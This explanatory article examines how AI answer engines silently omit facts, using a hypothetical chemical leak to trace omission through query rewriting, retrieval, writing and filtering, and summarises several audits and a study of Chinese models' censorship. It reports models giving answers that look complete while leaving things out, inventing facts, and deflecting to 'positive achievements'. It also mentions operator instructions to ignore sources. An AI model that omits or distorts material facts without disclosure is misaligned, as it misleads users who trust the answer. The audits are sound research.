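# Omission in AI-Generated Answers: Whether It Is Harder to Detect Than Demotion in a Feed, and What Audits Can Catch

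## How does an answer engine turn many sources into one answer?

An answer engine is a search engine or chatbot that replies to a question with text it has written, usually citing a few sources. Examples are ChatGPT, Perplexity, Google's Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews, which are AI-written summaries that sit above the search results for some queries. Older search engines returned a ranked list of links. Google chose what went on the list, and *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) notes that readers decided which links to open and which publishers to believe. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) calls the change a move from navigation, where people pick from several sources, to synthesis, where they read one text in one voice. A written answer also lacks the second page that readers know a list of links has.

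Suppose that on a Tuesday night, a tank at a chemical plant leaks solvent into the river upstream of Arden Falls, a small town. By Wednesday noon, three local outlets have reported it: the weekly newspaper on its website, a radio station, and a news page run by two retired teachers. No national paper has picked it up. On Wednesday evening, a resident asks whether the tap water is safe.

On an ordinary results page, the three stories are most likely to be demoted, which means the search engine places them lower or shows them to fewer people without deleting them. Somebody who scrolls far enough will find them. A written answer can leave out the leak altogether. Omission here means the absence, intended or not, of a fact or view that belongs in an answer by some stated standard, such as "any incident in the past week that could affect the town's supply". The definition needs a standard because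 every answer leaves out nearly everything that is true.

Framing keeps the leak in the answer but uses emphasis, order and wording that make one reading more likely. For example, the answer might open with the company's assurances and mention the dead fish only in a last subordinate clause. A refusal is an open failure to answer, such as an error, a stock message or a stated unwillingness. The resident learns nothing about the river, but she knows she has to look elsewhere. A silent omission gives her no such cue because the answer looks finished. It covers where the town's water comes from, how hard it is and how it did in last year's tests, and it cites the utility. Some papers call refusal "hard censorship" and silent omission "soft censorship", but these terms can mislead because both can happen without a censor.

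### How many people read these answers

Weekly use of AI chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year, according to *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter in the latest Digital News Report from the Reuters Institute (2026) at the University of Oxford. The report draws on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Only 1% of respondents call a chatbot their main source of news, and the trade publication Press Gazette pointed out that use for news is not rising in the UK or the US.

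Chatbots are still a minor source of news, but answers inside ordinary search reach far more people, on every kind of subject. In *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported over 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews and over 1 billion for AI Mode, Google's conversational search. By July Google had combined the two into one search experience, according to its *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). Users cannot switch AI Overviews off, but Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* describes a "Web" filter they can select after searching to see only links. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page reports that ChatGPT's search features had an average of about 185.6 million monthly recipients in the European Union over the six months to 30 September 2026. By then the European Commission had classified ChatGPT as a search engine under that act,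 the EU's law on the duties of online platforms. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to be classified this way, as Hajdari reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026).

Most of these answers cite sources, and a reader could follow the links to find what the answer lacks, but few do. The best-known measurement is Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, from July 2025, which used March 2025 browsing records from 900 US adults who had agreed to the tracking. In April, a scraping service repeated their Google searches to see which produced an AI summary, and Pew matched the results against what each person did next. People clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They ended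 the browsing session on 26% of pages with a summary and 16% of pages without.

Pew did not assign summaries at random, and the searches that trigger them are longer and more often questions, so part of the gap may come from the kind of search. The kind of search probably doesn't explain all of it, because Xu and colleagues cite a randomized field experiment in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%. People who go to a chatbot for news may click through more often. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from AI to the original story. Only about 9% of people in those markets use chatbots for news at all, so that is a little over four in ten users. However, the survey relied on self-reports, while Pew recorded actual behavior.

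### From question to answer, step by step

*Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) describes the core of the process. The system takes a question and any information it holds about the user. A language model turns the question into several search queries, and a search engine returns the top pages for each one. The model then writes an answer from summaries of these pages and gives each sentence its own set of citations to the pages.

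The leak can therefore go missing either because no page in S mentions it or because some page does but no sentence of r does. Someone who reads the sources can find the omission only in the second case. Commercial products also add a step at the start that determines whether to write an answer at all, and may add checks near the end.

**Deciding whether to answer.** Google's *AI features and your website* says an AI Overview appears only when Google's systems judge that it adds something to ordinary search. Xu and colleagues report that Google also withholds Overviews on topics it considers sensitive, dangerous or fast-moving, and that it publishes neither the criteria nor the thresholds. A chemical leak could be all three. If Google withholds the Overview, the resident gets the ordinary list of links, which may well be better for her. But Google seems to be holding back less often. The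 Reuters Institute found AI Overviews restricted in the UK for queries about the latest news, but by late July Tobitt, in *Google adds Top Stories links to many news-related AI summaries* (2026), saw signs that Google was increasingly using them to summarise breaking news.

ChatGPT differs at this point because it doesn't always search. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says it may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information. If it doesn't search, it writes from what it learned in training, which doesn't include a leak from last night.

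An outsider can see whether an answer appeared but not why. Aral and colleagues ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025 and found that the share of Covid queries with an AI answer rose from 1% to 66%. Since the queries were identical, the change must have come from Google's side. Aral and colleagues interpret it as a policy decision that followed the change of US president. That is plausible, but better technology could explain some of the increase, and an outsider can't separate the two effects. Xu and colleagues found a clue in the page's code for only seven of their 55,393 queries: a message, invisible to the user, that no AI Overview was available.

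According to OpenAI, ChatGPT typically rewrites a question as one or more targeted queries, sends them to an outside search provider, and may send narrower ones after the first results come back. Google calls its own version "query fan-out". Its current guide for site owners gives the example of a question about a lawn full of weeds, which might lead to searches for the best herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention.

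The leak can easily be lost when the engine rewrites the question as search queries. "Is the tap water in Arden Falls safe?" could become "Arden Falls water quality report 2026" and "Arden Falls water hardness". Both are sensible queries, but neither has much to do with a storage tank. Saved personal details can also change the queries, so two neighbours who ask the same question may set off different searches. In OpenAI's example, a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, and the request becomes a search for vegan ones. Some of these queries are visible from outside. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) recorded the search queries that ChatGPT and Perplexity reported, but treats them as incomplete traces.

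**Retrieval.** The system fetches the documents that the model will write from. Google uses a page only if it has indexed the page, the page is eligible to appear in search with a text snippet, and the site is included in Google's generative AI features. OpenAI asks sites to allow its crawler, the program that collects pages. Each of these conditions could exclude one of the three sources on the leak. Google may not have indexed the teachers' page yet, the radio station's hosting company may block AI crawlers, and the newspaper may have opted out through a control that Google began testing in June 2026. Sites that use this control, described in Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, neither appear in AI answers nor help to ground them. Publishers have commercial reasons to consider using it that are unrelated to any particular story.

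Pages that qualify still have to rank among the top k. Aral and colleagues found that AI search linked more to the thousand busiest websites than traditional search did, and less to the long tail of small sites, which includes small-town weeklies. An outsider also can't reconstruct S from the links further down the page, because 29.8% of the domains that AI Overviews cited in the study by Xu and colleagues were absent from the first page of results for the same query.

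Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced reports that, since June 2026, have let some site owners see how often their pages appear in Google's AI answers, which readers cannot see. Google's guide also mentions an "impression share", the proportion of AI answers on a group of queries that linked to the site. The newspaper's editor could notice a share near zero on questions about the town's water. However, the measure counts links to any of the site's pages, so it would be just as high if the answers cited the newspaper's article on the new swimming pool.

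Retrieved pages hold far more text than an answer can use, so the system picks out the passages that seem relevant to the question. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) reports that engines built on Gemini, GPT and Claude models tend to select text that is comprehensive, attributes claims to authoritative sources, keeps to a single topic and has a neutral tone. An early bulletin about a leak tends to run four paragraphs and rely on one fire officer and a neighbour, so the utility's annual report fits every one of these traits much better.

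Defences against manipulation also filter out sources. Some companies plant or rewrite web pages to get into AI answers, a practice known as generative engine optimization. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) gives instructions for a model to grade each search result for reliability and remove the ones that look like an attack. The model could mistake three small newsrooms for an attack if they all rewrote the same fire service press release and published nearly identical text within an hour. The instructions also tell the model to record which results it kept and which it used for the answer. An operator with this log could see exactly where the leak dropped out, but a reader can't see the log.

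**Writing.** The model has little room when it writes the answer. The median AI summary in Pew's data was 67 words long. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) found that answer engines tend to extract from assertive, explanatory prose and then write with fewer hedges than their sources. Careful reporting on the first day of an accident is full of hedges, so the model may not use sentences from the most scrupulous of the three newsrooms.

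Besides the web pages, the model's training data and the operator's standing instructions also affect the wording. From its training data, the model has learned what an answer about tap water usually covers, which for most towns on most days is hardness, chlorine and the annual test. A mention of a leak has to displace some of those topics. The standing instructions are text that the company running the engine sends to the model with each question. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* gives an example that tells the model to write a concise answer in an unbiased, journalistic tone, using only the search results provided and ignoring irrelevant ones. These instructions are mostly harmless, but "concise" and "irrelevant" both require the model to decide what to leave out. An operator could also tell the model to ignore particular subjects or sources, as came to light with the chatbot Grok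 in 2025. Readers don't normally see these instructions, and they are even less likely to see the training data.

**Filtering.** An operator can also check the draft for problems such as dangerous instructions or defamation. A paragraph containing "solvent", "poisoning" and a company's name might trigger this filter. If the filter blocks the whole answer, the resident gets a refusal, which she can recognise and an auditor can count. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues counted 168 refusals in some 60,000 responses to everyday questions. If the system instead deletes the offending sentence or has the model write a new draft, she gets an answer with no sign that anything was left out.

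**Attaching citations.** The engine adds links last. ChatGPT may offer a "Sources" button that lists the cited pages and some other relevant ones. This list is the most useful evidence the public gets of how the answer was made. If it includes the newspaper's story but the answer leaves out the leak, a reader can discover the omission by opening the story. If the story isn't listed, she can't tell whether the engine never found it, discarded it, or used it without listing it.

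### Small tilts compound

A fact has to get through all of these steps, and the chances multiply. Take three of them and some made-up numbers. Say the leak has a 0.8 chance of being in the retrieved pages, a 0.7 chance of being in the chosen passages if it was in the pages, and a 0.6 chance of being in the text if it was in the passages. Then it reaches the answer with probability

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336,

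or about 34% of the time. Now cut each chance by a tenth, to 0.72, 0.63 and 0.54. The product is 0.245, or 24%. No single step looks much different from before, yet the leak has lost more than a quarter of its appearances (0.9³ is 0.73). Over seven steps the same tilt would cost it more than half, since 0.9⁷ is 0.48. The drop from 34% to 24% is also hard to see from outside. By the usual statistical conventions, it would take roughly 390 independent runs before the change and another 390 after it to have a good chance of telling the two rates apart.

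Coverage by three outlets raises the chance of retrieving at least one story, but by less than it would if the retrievals were independent, because one badly rewritten query can miss all three. If they were independent and each story had a 40% chance of retrieval, the chance of getting at least one would be 1 − 0.6³, or 78%.

The sum assumes that bias at one step doesn't affect the next. *Answer Bubbles* suggests the actual bias can be worse, since its central finding is that biases in source selection grow when the model writes the answer.

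### Why the same question gets different answers

The leak can appear in some answers and not others. At 34%, about one in three neighbours who ask the same question on the same evening will read about it.

*Ask Again*, by Busch-Geertsema and colleagues, measures how much answers vary. Over four days in July 2026, the researchers put 200 questions that call for a list to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked each question 50 times per engine from Germany and 50 times from the United States, without logging in. Two runs of the same request named a different first item 32% of the time. On average, 60% of the combined items in two lists appeared in both, and the other 40% appeared in only one. Many of the questions have several good answers, and missing one, such as a particular board game, does no harm, so the 40% is not an omission rate. But because answers vary this much, little can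 be concluded from a single answer that lacks an item.

Answers vary between runs partly because a language model usually picks each next word by a weighted random draw, so the same material can yield different text. Searches can also return different pages, and operators route requests to different models and run experiments on live traffic. Google says AI Mode and AI Overviews may use different models and techniques. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues could not determine how much each cause contributed, but they showed that visible differences in searching explain little of the variation between runs. When two ChatGPT runs issued the same query and cited the same domains, their lists scored 0.82 on a measure of ranked agreement where 1 means identical, compared with 0.73 for ChatGPT runs in general. Runs minutes apart were no more alike than runs further apart.

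The lists differed more between engines than between repeated runs of the same engine. Asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala, a buffalo race, first in every run. Perplexity never listed it and gave the same three other sports every time. In 14 of the 200 questions, there was an item that one engine almost always listed first and another never mentioned. Only repeating the question can distinguish a consistent omission like this from random variation.

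### Open and named questions

A named question names the matter it is about, as in "What happened at the chemical plant in Arden Falls?" An open question doesn't name the matter, as in "What is in the news in Arden Falls today?" The resident's question about tap water is also open with respect to the leak, even though it is specific about water.

The wording of the question matters at nearly every step. If the question names the plant, the rewritten queries will too, which makes the local stories much easier to retrieve and passages about the accident more relevant. If the answer still omits the leak, the person asking will probably notice, because she asked about it. With an open question, the leak has to compete with everything else that happened in town, and she has nothing to check the answer against. There is some evidence that engines also differ more on open questions. In *Ask Again*,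 the gap between engines was more than twice as large for the most open-ended quarter of questions as for the most determinate quarter. However, Busch-Geertsema and colleagues sorted the questions by how much the answers varied, which is not quite the same as whether a question names a specific event.

Only someone who has already heard of the leak can ask about it by name. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 35% of people who use chatbots for news ask for the latest news, which is a very open question. More of them, 42%, ask follow-up questions, which are more specific. But a follow-up usually takes its subject from the previous answer, so a resident whose first answer was about water hardness will ask more about that rather than about the leak.

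## What do AI answers leave out in ordinary use?

Several research groups have audited answer engines without suspecting deliberate concealment. They asked thousands of everyday questions and recorded whether an answer appeared, which sources it cited and how well those sources supported it. Only a few groups checked for facts that the answers should have included but didn't.

### How often Google writes an answer

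Xu and colleagues took their 55,393 searches from Google Trends, which lists searches that are rising in popularity, and ran them from 13 March to 21 April 2026. They ran every search from the same location in Virginia, each in a fresh browser with no history. An AI Overview appeared for 13.7% of the searches. The rate was 46.1% for hobbies and leisure, 26.6% for health and 7.5% for politics. The low rate for politics fits Google's stated caution about sensitive topics, although health is also sensitive and its rate was well above average.

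Other studies report far higher rates of Overviews. *Answer Bubbles*, a University of Illinois audit of 11,000 searches, found an Overview for 57.8% of them, and Aral and colleagues found one for 66% of the Covid queries they ran in 2025. In *Google's AI health summaries cite YouTube more than any medical source*, Jacobs reports that a search-marketing company found one for more than 82% of the 50,807 German health searches it ran in December 2025.

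The main reason for the gap is the choice of queries. About half of the trending searches concerned sport, where people tend to type a team's name and want the score. Only 7.6% of all the searches began with a question word such as "how" or "is". Google showed an Overview for 64.7% of these and for 9.5% of the rest, which together give the overall figure:

0.076 × 64.7% + 0.924 × 9.5% = 13.7%.

If questions and other searches had been evenly split, the same two rates would have given a total of 37%. *Answer Bubbles* used real searches by people looking for information, drawn equally from 11 topics, so sport made up only a small part. Neither 13.7% nor 57.8% is the share of all Google searches that get an Overview. Whether the resident of Arden Falls gets one depends a good deal on how they word the search. In the data from Xu and colleagues, searches that began with "is" produced an Overview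 55.5% of the time, while three-word searches that weren't questions, such as "Arden Falls water", produced one 12.6% of the time.

Google may also have changed its policy on political searches between studies. ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, reported Overviews on nearly half of the political and news searches it examined between April and June 2025. States United's *AI and Elections*, an audit of AI answers to American voters' questions, found that around 2 February 2026 Google began replacing written summaries with lists of links, most noticeably for election questions. Xu and colleagues started their study less than six weeks later.

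*Informationsroulette bei den Landtagswahlen* (Reuter, 2026) describes how the non-profit AlgorithmWatch audited Google's AI Overviews before the September 2026 elections in three German states. In July, AlgorithmWatch sent almost 4,500 queries through an interface that Google offers to researchers. Overviews appeared unevenly, cited few sources and leaned towards positive wording. According to Reuter, the main finding was that outsiders could hardly follow Google's choices.

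### Whether the cited pages support the answer

Xu and colleagues used a language model to split 7,491 Overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the text of the pages that the Overview cited. The cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and gave conflicting information about 1.4%. No cited page mentioned the remaining 7.0%.

The paper labels claims in this last group "Omitted" because they are missing from the sources, not from the answer. The check would probably catch an Overview that invented a chemical leak, but an Overview that left out a leak reported by all of its sources could still score 100%.

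The total of 11.0% unsupported claims is probably too high. The researchers didn't collect text from social media and video sites, and if those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the total would fall to about 5.3%. Some weather and school-closure pages had also changed by the time the crawler read them. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. The model was less accurate at splitting the Overviews into claims. In a sample of 100 Overviews, it missed 273 facts, or about one in six, so those facts were never checked.

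The sites that Overviews cited from beyond the first page of results scored slightly higher for credibility than the cited sites that appeared on it. The scale runs from 0 to 1 and combines ratings by experts and the public. Overall, the sites in Overviews averaged 0.732 and the sites on the first page 0.611. Aral and colleagues had found the opposite, that AI search cited more low-credibility sources. The result depends partly on how far down the page the comparison goes. When compared with only the top three links for the same search, the Overviews' sources scored slightly lower, averaging 0.736 against 0.753 for the links.

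The full first page scores badly because half of its links lead to social media, forums and video sites, compared with only 14.2% of Overview citations. A reader who stops at the Overview therefore sees much less of what ordinary people have posted. In Arden Falls, those posts might include the first photographs of dead fish and many false rumours.

### Which sources carry the text

*Answer Bubbles* compared AI Overviews and ordinary Google results with OpenAI's model GPT-4o-mini, which answered each query once with web search and once without. The paper measured the overlap between two systems' 100 most-cited websites by dividing the number of sites on both lists by the number on at least one. The overlap was 24% (about 39 shared sites) between GPT with search and AI Overviews, and 68% (about 81 shared sites) between AI Overviews and ordinary results. GPT took 0.1% of its citations from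 social platforms, compared with 8.5% for AI Overviews.

Newer models also differ from one another. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) traced the sources five models used when asked about the 2026 US Senate races, and found that Grok favoured the New York Times while Claude relied on Wikipedia.

A source can be on the list of citations and still contribute almost nothing to the answer. To measure this, *Answer Bubbles* splits an answer into n claims, merging duplicates, and splits each cited source into blocks of about 100 words. A language model estimates the probability that a given block supports a given claim. For each claim the formula keeps only the source's best block, and then it averages over the claims:

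coverage of source k = (1/n) × Σᵢ max_b P(block b of source k supports claim i).

Suppose an answer about the Arden Falls water makes ten claims, and the newspaper's article clearly supports only five of them. The article's coverage is 0.5 whether it contains 40 facts, of which the answer omits 35, or 400, of which the answer omits 395. The five supported claims could all concern the history of the waterworks, and the answer could omit the leak. The formula therefore measures how much the answer relies on a source. Measuring how much of the source the answer omits would require averaging over the source's facts instead. The share of facts included would then be 5/40, or 12.5%, in the first case and 1.25% in the second.

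The paper is inconsistent about what coverage measures. A table caption describes it as the fraction of the source's content that the summary contains, and the text concludes that Google's summaries capture less of their sources than GPT's, with average coverage of 0.447 against 0.500. By the formula, however, the average source supported 45% of the claims in an Overview and 50% of the claims in a GPT answer. Overviews in this part of the study had 5.0 sources on average and GPT answers had 2.7, so each Overview source could support a smaller share of the claims even if Google left out no more than GPT did.

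The measure is still useful for comparing sources within the same answer. In AI Overviews, social media and forum pages scored 22.1 percentage points below the average of the sources cited alongside them. Negatively worded pages scored 13.8 points below, while Wikipedia scored 5.4 points above. For GPT with search, the gap for negatively worded pages was 3.7 points and may have been due to chance.

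The second result is weak evidence that Google's answers leave out bad news, even though reports of a leak that poisoned a river are bound to be negatively worded. An Overview could draw on a neutrally worded utility notice and still mention the leak. The study also examined each trait separately, so some of the negative pages may have scored low because they were forum posts.

Pages under 200 words appeared to be heavily under-used, but *Answer Bubbles* acknowledges that much of this gap comes from the scoring formula. A long page has more blocks, so one is more likely to match a claim by chance. In a smaller sample, when the researchers averaged over all of a page's blocks instead of keeping the best one, the gap for short pages in AI Overviews shrank from 21.7 points to 1.1. They report this test only for length, but forum posts are often short, so part of their 22.1-point gap may have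 the same cause. The paper also cautions that its scores can't show whether a neglected source deserved more space, since it may have been redundant or bad.

In the study, hedging words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of the text that GPT wrote without searching, 1.5% of what it wrote with search, and 1.0% of AI Overviews. The last two figures are 40% and 60% lower than the first, which comes from a model writing from memory. The paper argues that answers sound more certain than the pages behind them, but it doesn't measure hedging in those pages. Google's Overviews also come from a different model, so search may not account for the whole 60% drop.

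### What happens to a forum discussion

*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) compared answers from Reddit Answers, a tool that writes answers from posts on the discussion site Reddit, with the comments they quoted. It found slightly more hedging in the answers (4.7% of words) than in the comments (4.0%), so AI answers do not always lose the hedging in their sources.

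The larger change was in first-person words such as "I" and "my", which fell from 3.3% of the text in the comments to 0.06% in the answers. For example, "My tap water smelled of paint on Tuesday night" might become "tap water can sometimes smell of paint", which leaves out that somebody in Arden Falls smelled it, and when.

For the audit, the researchers turned posts from 20 advice and support communities into 10,000 short questions and put each one to Reddit Answers three times. They also collected the full threads behind the answers, which contained 14.68 million comments, so they could compare the comments the tool used with those it did not use from the same thread.

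The tool tended to select comments with high scores. The median selected comment outscored 91% of its thread, compared with 45% for the median unselected comment. Comments with a score of zero or below made up 5.1% of all comments but only 0.53% of those selected. The tool also tended to select early comments. The median selected comment arrived 1.2 hours after the original post, compared with 5.9 hours for the median unselected comment, so a correction posted the next morning is less likely to be included. The tool almost never used comments that moderators had pinned or marked as official. Leaving these out is usually sensible because many only remind people of the rules, but a moderator might also pin a safety warning, such as one telling people to stay out of a river.

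Goyal and colleagues couldn't directly measure how well each comment answered the question, and popular comments may often be the better answers. They tested how sensitive their results were to this problem, and the findings on votes, formal language and personal experience held up.

Most differences between repeated answers from Reddit's tool came from retrieval. For the larger communities, when two runs fetched identical posts, the answers were nearly identical in 89.6% of cases. When the runs fetched different posts, the answers were nearly identical in only one of 8,657 pairs. In *Ask Again*, visible differences in searching explained far less of the variation in commercial chatbots' answers. Reddit's tool is an easier case because it searches a single site and seems to write with very little randomness. It also refused only about 1% of questions, and nearly always the same ones.

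Other AI systems may never retrieve forum posts when they answer. Goyal and colleagues put 1,000 of the questions to two OpenAI models through the company's developer interface. When the researchers required a search, none of GPT-4o-mini's 2,105 citations were to Reddit, and only seven of GPT-5's 2,065 were. When the models could choose whether to search, GPT-4o-mini did so for 3.6% of the questions and GPT-5 for 20.0%. Both models are now old, and the ChatGPT app may search more often.

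### Sources that are missing for commercial reasons

Contracts and blocks also determine which sources an engine can use. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 news queries to four AI tools in October and November 2025 and examined more than 2,500 links. Its *Revealed* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Gemini did not use the BBC, the UK's most popular and most trusted news outlet, for any of the queries. Perplexity used it for 36% of them, and 52.5% of the AI Overviews that appeared used it. The Guardian was a source for 58% of ChatGPT's answers, the Telegraph for 4% and the Daily Mail for none.

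The BBC asks AI companies not to crawl its site. In City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*, OpenAI explained the omission by saying that it respects the choice of publishers like BBC News that don't want ChatGPT to use their content. The Guardian has a deal that lets OpenAI use its journalism in ChatGPT for a fee. That deal may help to explain the Guardian's prominence there, but it can't be the full explanation because the Guardian was also the top source on Google's Gemini.

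Blocking crawlers doesn't always keep a publisher out of AI answers either. Tobitt (2026), in *AI answers cite 'narrow range' of top newsbrands*, notes that the BBC was Perplexity's most-cited news source despite blocking its crawlers. Perplexity responded that it respects such blocks but works with outside companies that run their own crawlers.

IPPR's experiment was small, and an AI model wrote the queries. Google produced only 61 Overviews, so the 52.5% represents 32 answers. An answer can also leave out a source without leaving out the facts it reported. If an answer about a budget speech doesn't use the BBC, it can get the same figures from Reuters or a dozen newspapers. Local news doesn't have as many alternative sources. If the newspaper and the radio station in Arden Falls both opt out, only the retired teachers' page is left, and the chance of retrieving any story about the leak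 falls from the 78% calculated earlier to 40%.

Opting out has recently become easier. During the study by Xu and colleagues, a publisher could restrict Google's use of its pages in Overviews only through controls that also affected its ordinary search listings, which few publishers can do without. On 3 June 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority imposed new rules on Google, set out in its *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026). Google must give publishers effective control over the use of their search content in generative AI, publish a clear explanation of how it uses that content, and attribute it properly in its AI answers.

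The CMA expects the rules to strengthen publishers' position in negotiations with Google. It has not set payment terms, and in January it planned to wait 12 months before deciding whether to go further. Until publishers get a deal they like, their main way to put pressure on Google is to withhold their content, and some readers will get answers that leave that content out.

How much is left out of AI answers depends on whether publishers can withdraw individual pages or only whole sites. According to PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today*, Google told the CMA that it could build page-level controls but would need the full nine-month implementation period. If the Arden Falls newspaper uses a site-wide control, it withdraws its report on the leak along with everything else it publishes. Page-level controls would let it withhold only its original reporting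 and leave its event listings in. That might be good business, but it would remove the articles that no other outlet can replace. Attribution shows readers which publishers contributed to an answer, but not which ones withdrew. IPPR wants "nutrition labels" on AI news that would explain how the engine selected its sources.

### Looking for facts that should be there

An answer can cite credible sources, draw on them evenly and support every claim, yet still fail to mention a leak. Only someone who already knows about the leak can notice that it is missing.

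The largest attempt to use such knowledge is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 shared questions about the news to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers on several criteria, including context, meaning whether an answer gives enough information and relevant views for a non-expert to understand the matter without being misled.

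Overall, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems affected 31%, accuracy problems 20% and context problems 14%. Copilot did worst on context, at 23%, while the others were around 10%. Sweden's public broadcaster suggested this was because Copilot writes the shortest answers. If so, AI Overviews, which are also short, may have the same weakness, but the study didn't test them.

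The EBU report gives examples of AI answers that left out events or one side of a debate. Copilot answered a question about recovering the sunken superyacht *Bayesian* without mentioning that a diver had died during the preparations almost a month earlier and that the accident had caused a long delay. In an answer about China's exports, it cited an article based on a radio debate and gave only one side's view.

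ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024, or about 11%. According to the source, researchers had enough information to study only 29 of those events in detail, so the correct figure was 25 of 29, or 86%. Both of ChatGPT's numbers appear in the source, so a claim-by-claim check might well pass them.

The assistants almost never refused to answer. Across 3,113 questions, including extra ones that individual broadcasters added, the journalists recorded 17 refusals, or 0.5%, down from 3% in an earlier BBC study. When an assistant lacked information, users mostly got an answer that looked complete.

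The 14% is the share of answers that journalists judged to have a serious problem, and it doesn't measure how many facts were missing. Their judgments probably differed, since the rate ranged from 4% to 24% between broadcasters. The broadcasters have a commercial and professional interest in the result, and they asked the assistants to use reporting from the broadcasters' own outlets where possible, which may have limited what the assistants read. The tests are also a year and a half old. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with any significant problem had already fallen from 51% to 37% between its two rounds of testing. Newer models may also handle context better, but *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes later audits in which chatbots got facts right and still failed on context and judgment.

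Goyal and colleagues tested for missing items without relying on a journalist's judgment. They made each question from a real Reddit post, so they knew of at least one relevant post. Reddit Answers listed that post among its sources for 35.7% of questions from large communities and 42.6% of those from small ones. In a sample of 589 questions, 79.3% of the answers had no source that matched the question more closely than the original post. Leaving out the original post does no harm if the tool finds another that is just as good, which was more likely where many people had asked nearly the same thing. The tool retrieved posts with more votes more often. In large communities, multiplying a post's score by about 2.7 raised its odds of retrieval by 24%.

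This test covers only retrieval, so it can't show whether the facts in a post reached the answer by another route. The EBU's journalists looked at the answers but rated them instead of counting missing facts. To count missing facts, an auditor would need to write a list, before reading any answers, of the facts a complete answer should include. For Arden Falls, the list might contain the leak, the solvent's name, the time the solvent reached the water intake and the utility's advice on drinking the water. An answer about water hardness and last year's tests would score zero out of four, even if its citations were good.

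## What happens when a government or company wants something left out?

None of the audits described so far looked for deliberate suppression. Much of the research that looks for it concerns China, where the law requires it. Since 15 August 2023, China's Interim Measures have prohibited AI services from generating content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes how the state enforces these rules. Companies must pass a security assessment before offering a service to the public, and the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, audits them for compliance. After a campaign in 2025, the regulator reported that companies had become more accurate at blocking politically sensitive content.

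### What Chinese models leave out

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine language models, four from China and five from the United States. The subjects included events that the government had censored on social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and topics whose Wikipedia pages China had blocked. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations, except Baidu's Ernie Bot, which they asked fewer times. They measured how often a model refused to answer, how long its answers were, and how often an answer was "completely inaccurate", meaning that it did not convey the key components of the correct answer. For a question about Gao Yu, for example, those components were that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her.

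When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. The Chinese models also tended to write shorter answers (BaiChuan's averaged only 172 characters), and this difference remained after Pan and Xu excluded refusals. The two groups differed less clearly in how often their answers were completely inaccurate. The rates ranged from about 8% to 22% for the Chinese models and from 6% to 10% for the American models that the researchers could score.

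Some of the completely inaccurate answers were made up, such as one that called Liu Xiaobo, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, a Japanese scientist. Some disputed the question itself. Others left information out without saying so, which Pan and Xu call "avoidance". Asked about internet censorship in China, one model wrote that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law and wants to create a clean space for the public, but didn't mention the Great Firewall, which blocks many foreign websites there. *DeepSeek for healthcare* reports that DeepSeek gave a similar reply when asked about the Chinese government's past failings in public health, writing that it was important to focus on "positive achievements".

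The rate of complete inaccuracy is an unreliable count of silent omissions. It includes invented answers, and some errors may occur because a model knows too little about an obscure dissident. It also misses partial omissions, such as an answer that calls Gao Yu an arrested journalist but leaves out why the authorities arrested her.

Pan and Xu tested whether something other than the law, such as training data, could explain the gap between Chinese and American models. After decades of censorship, Chinese web pages contain little about protests, so a model trained on them may produce little about them. If training data were the whole explanation, refusals should depend mainly on the language of the question. The models did refuse more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models.

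Commercial priorities or weaker technology could also explain the gap, but they should affect answers on harmless subjects too. Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on topics that Baidu's censored search engine also covers. The gap was much smaller on those questions, as one would expect if companies were suppressing particular subjects.

Neither test proves that the law caused the refusals, and Pan and Xu don't claim that it did. They compared existing models, which differ in many ways besides the law that applies to them. Their closest equivalent to a before-and-after comparison is ChatGLM, which came out before the Interim Measures took effect and refused least of the four Chinese models. But ChatGLM is only one model, and its academic origins could also explain why it refused less.

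### Fewer refusals, more rewording

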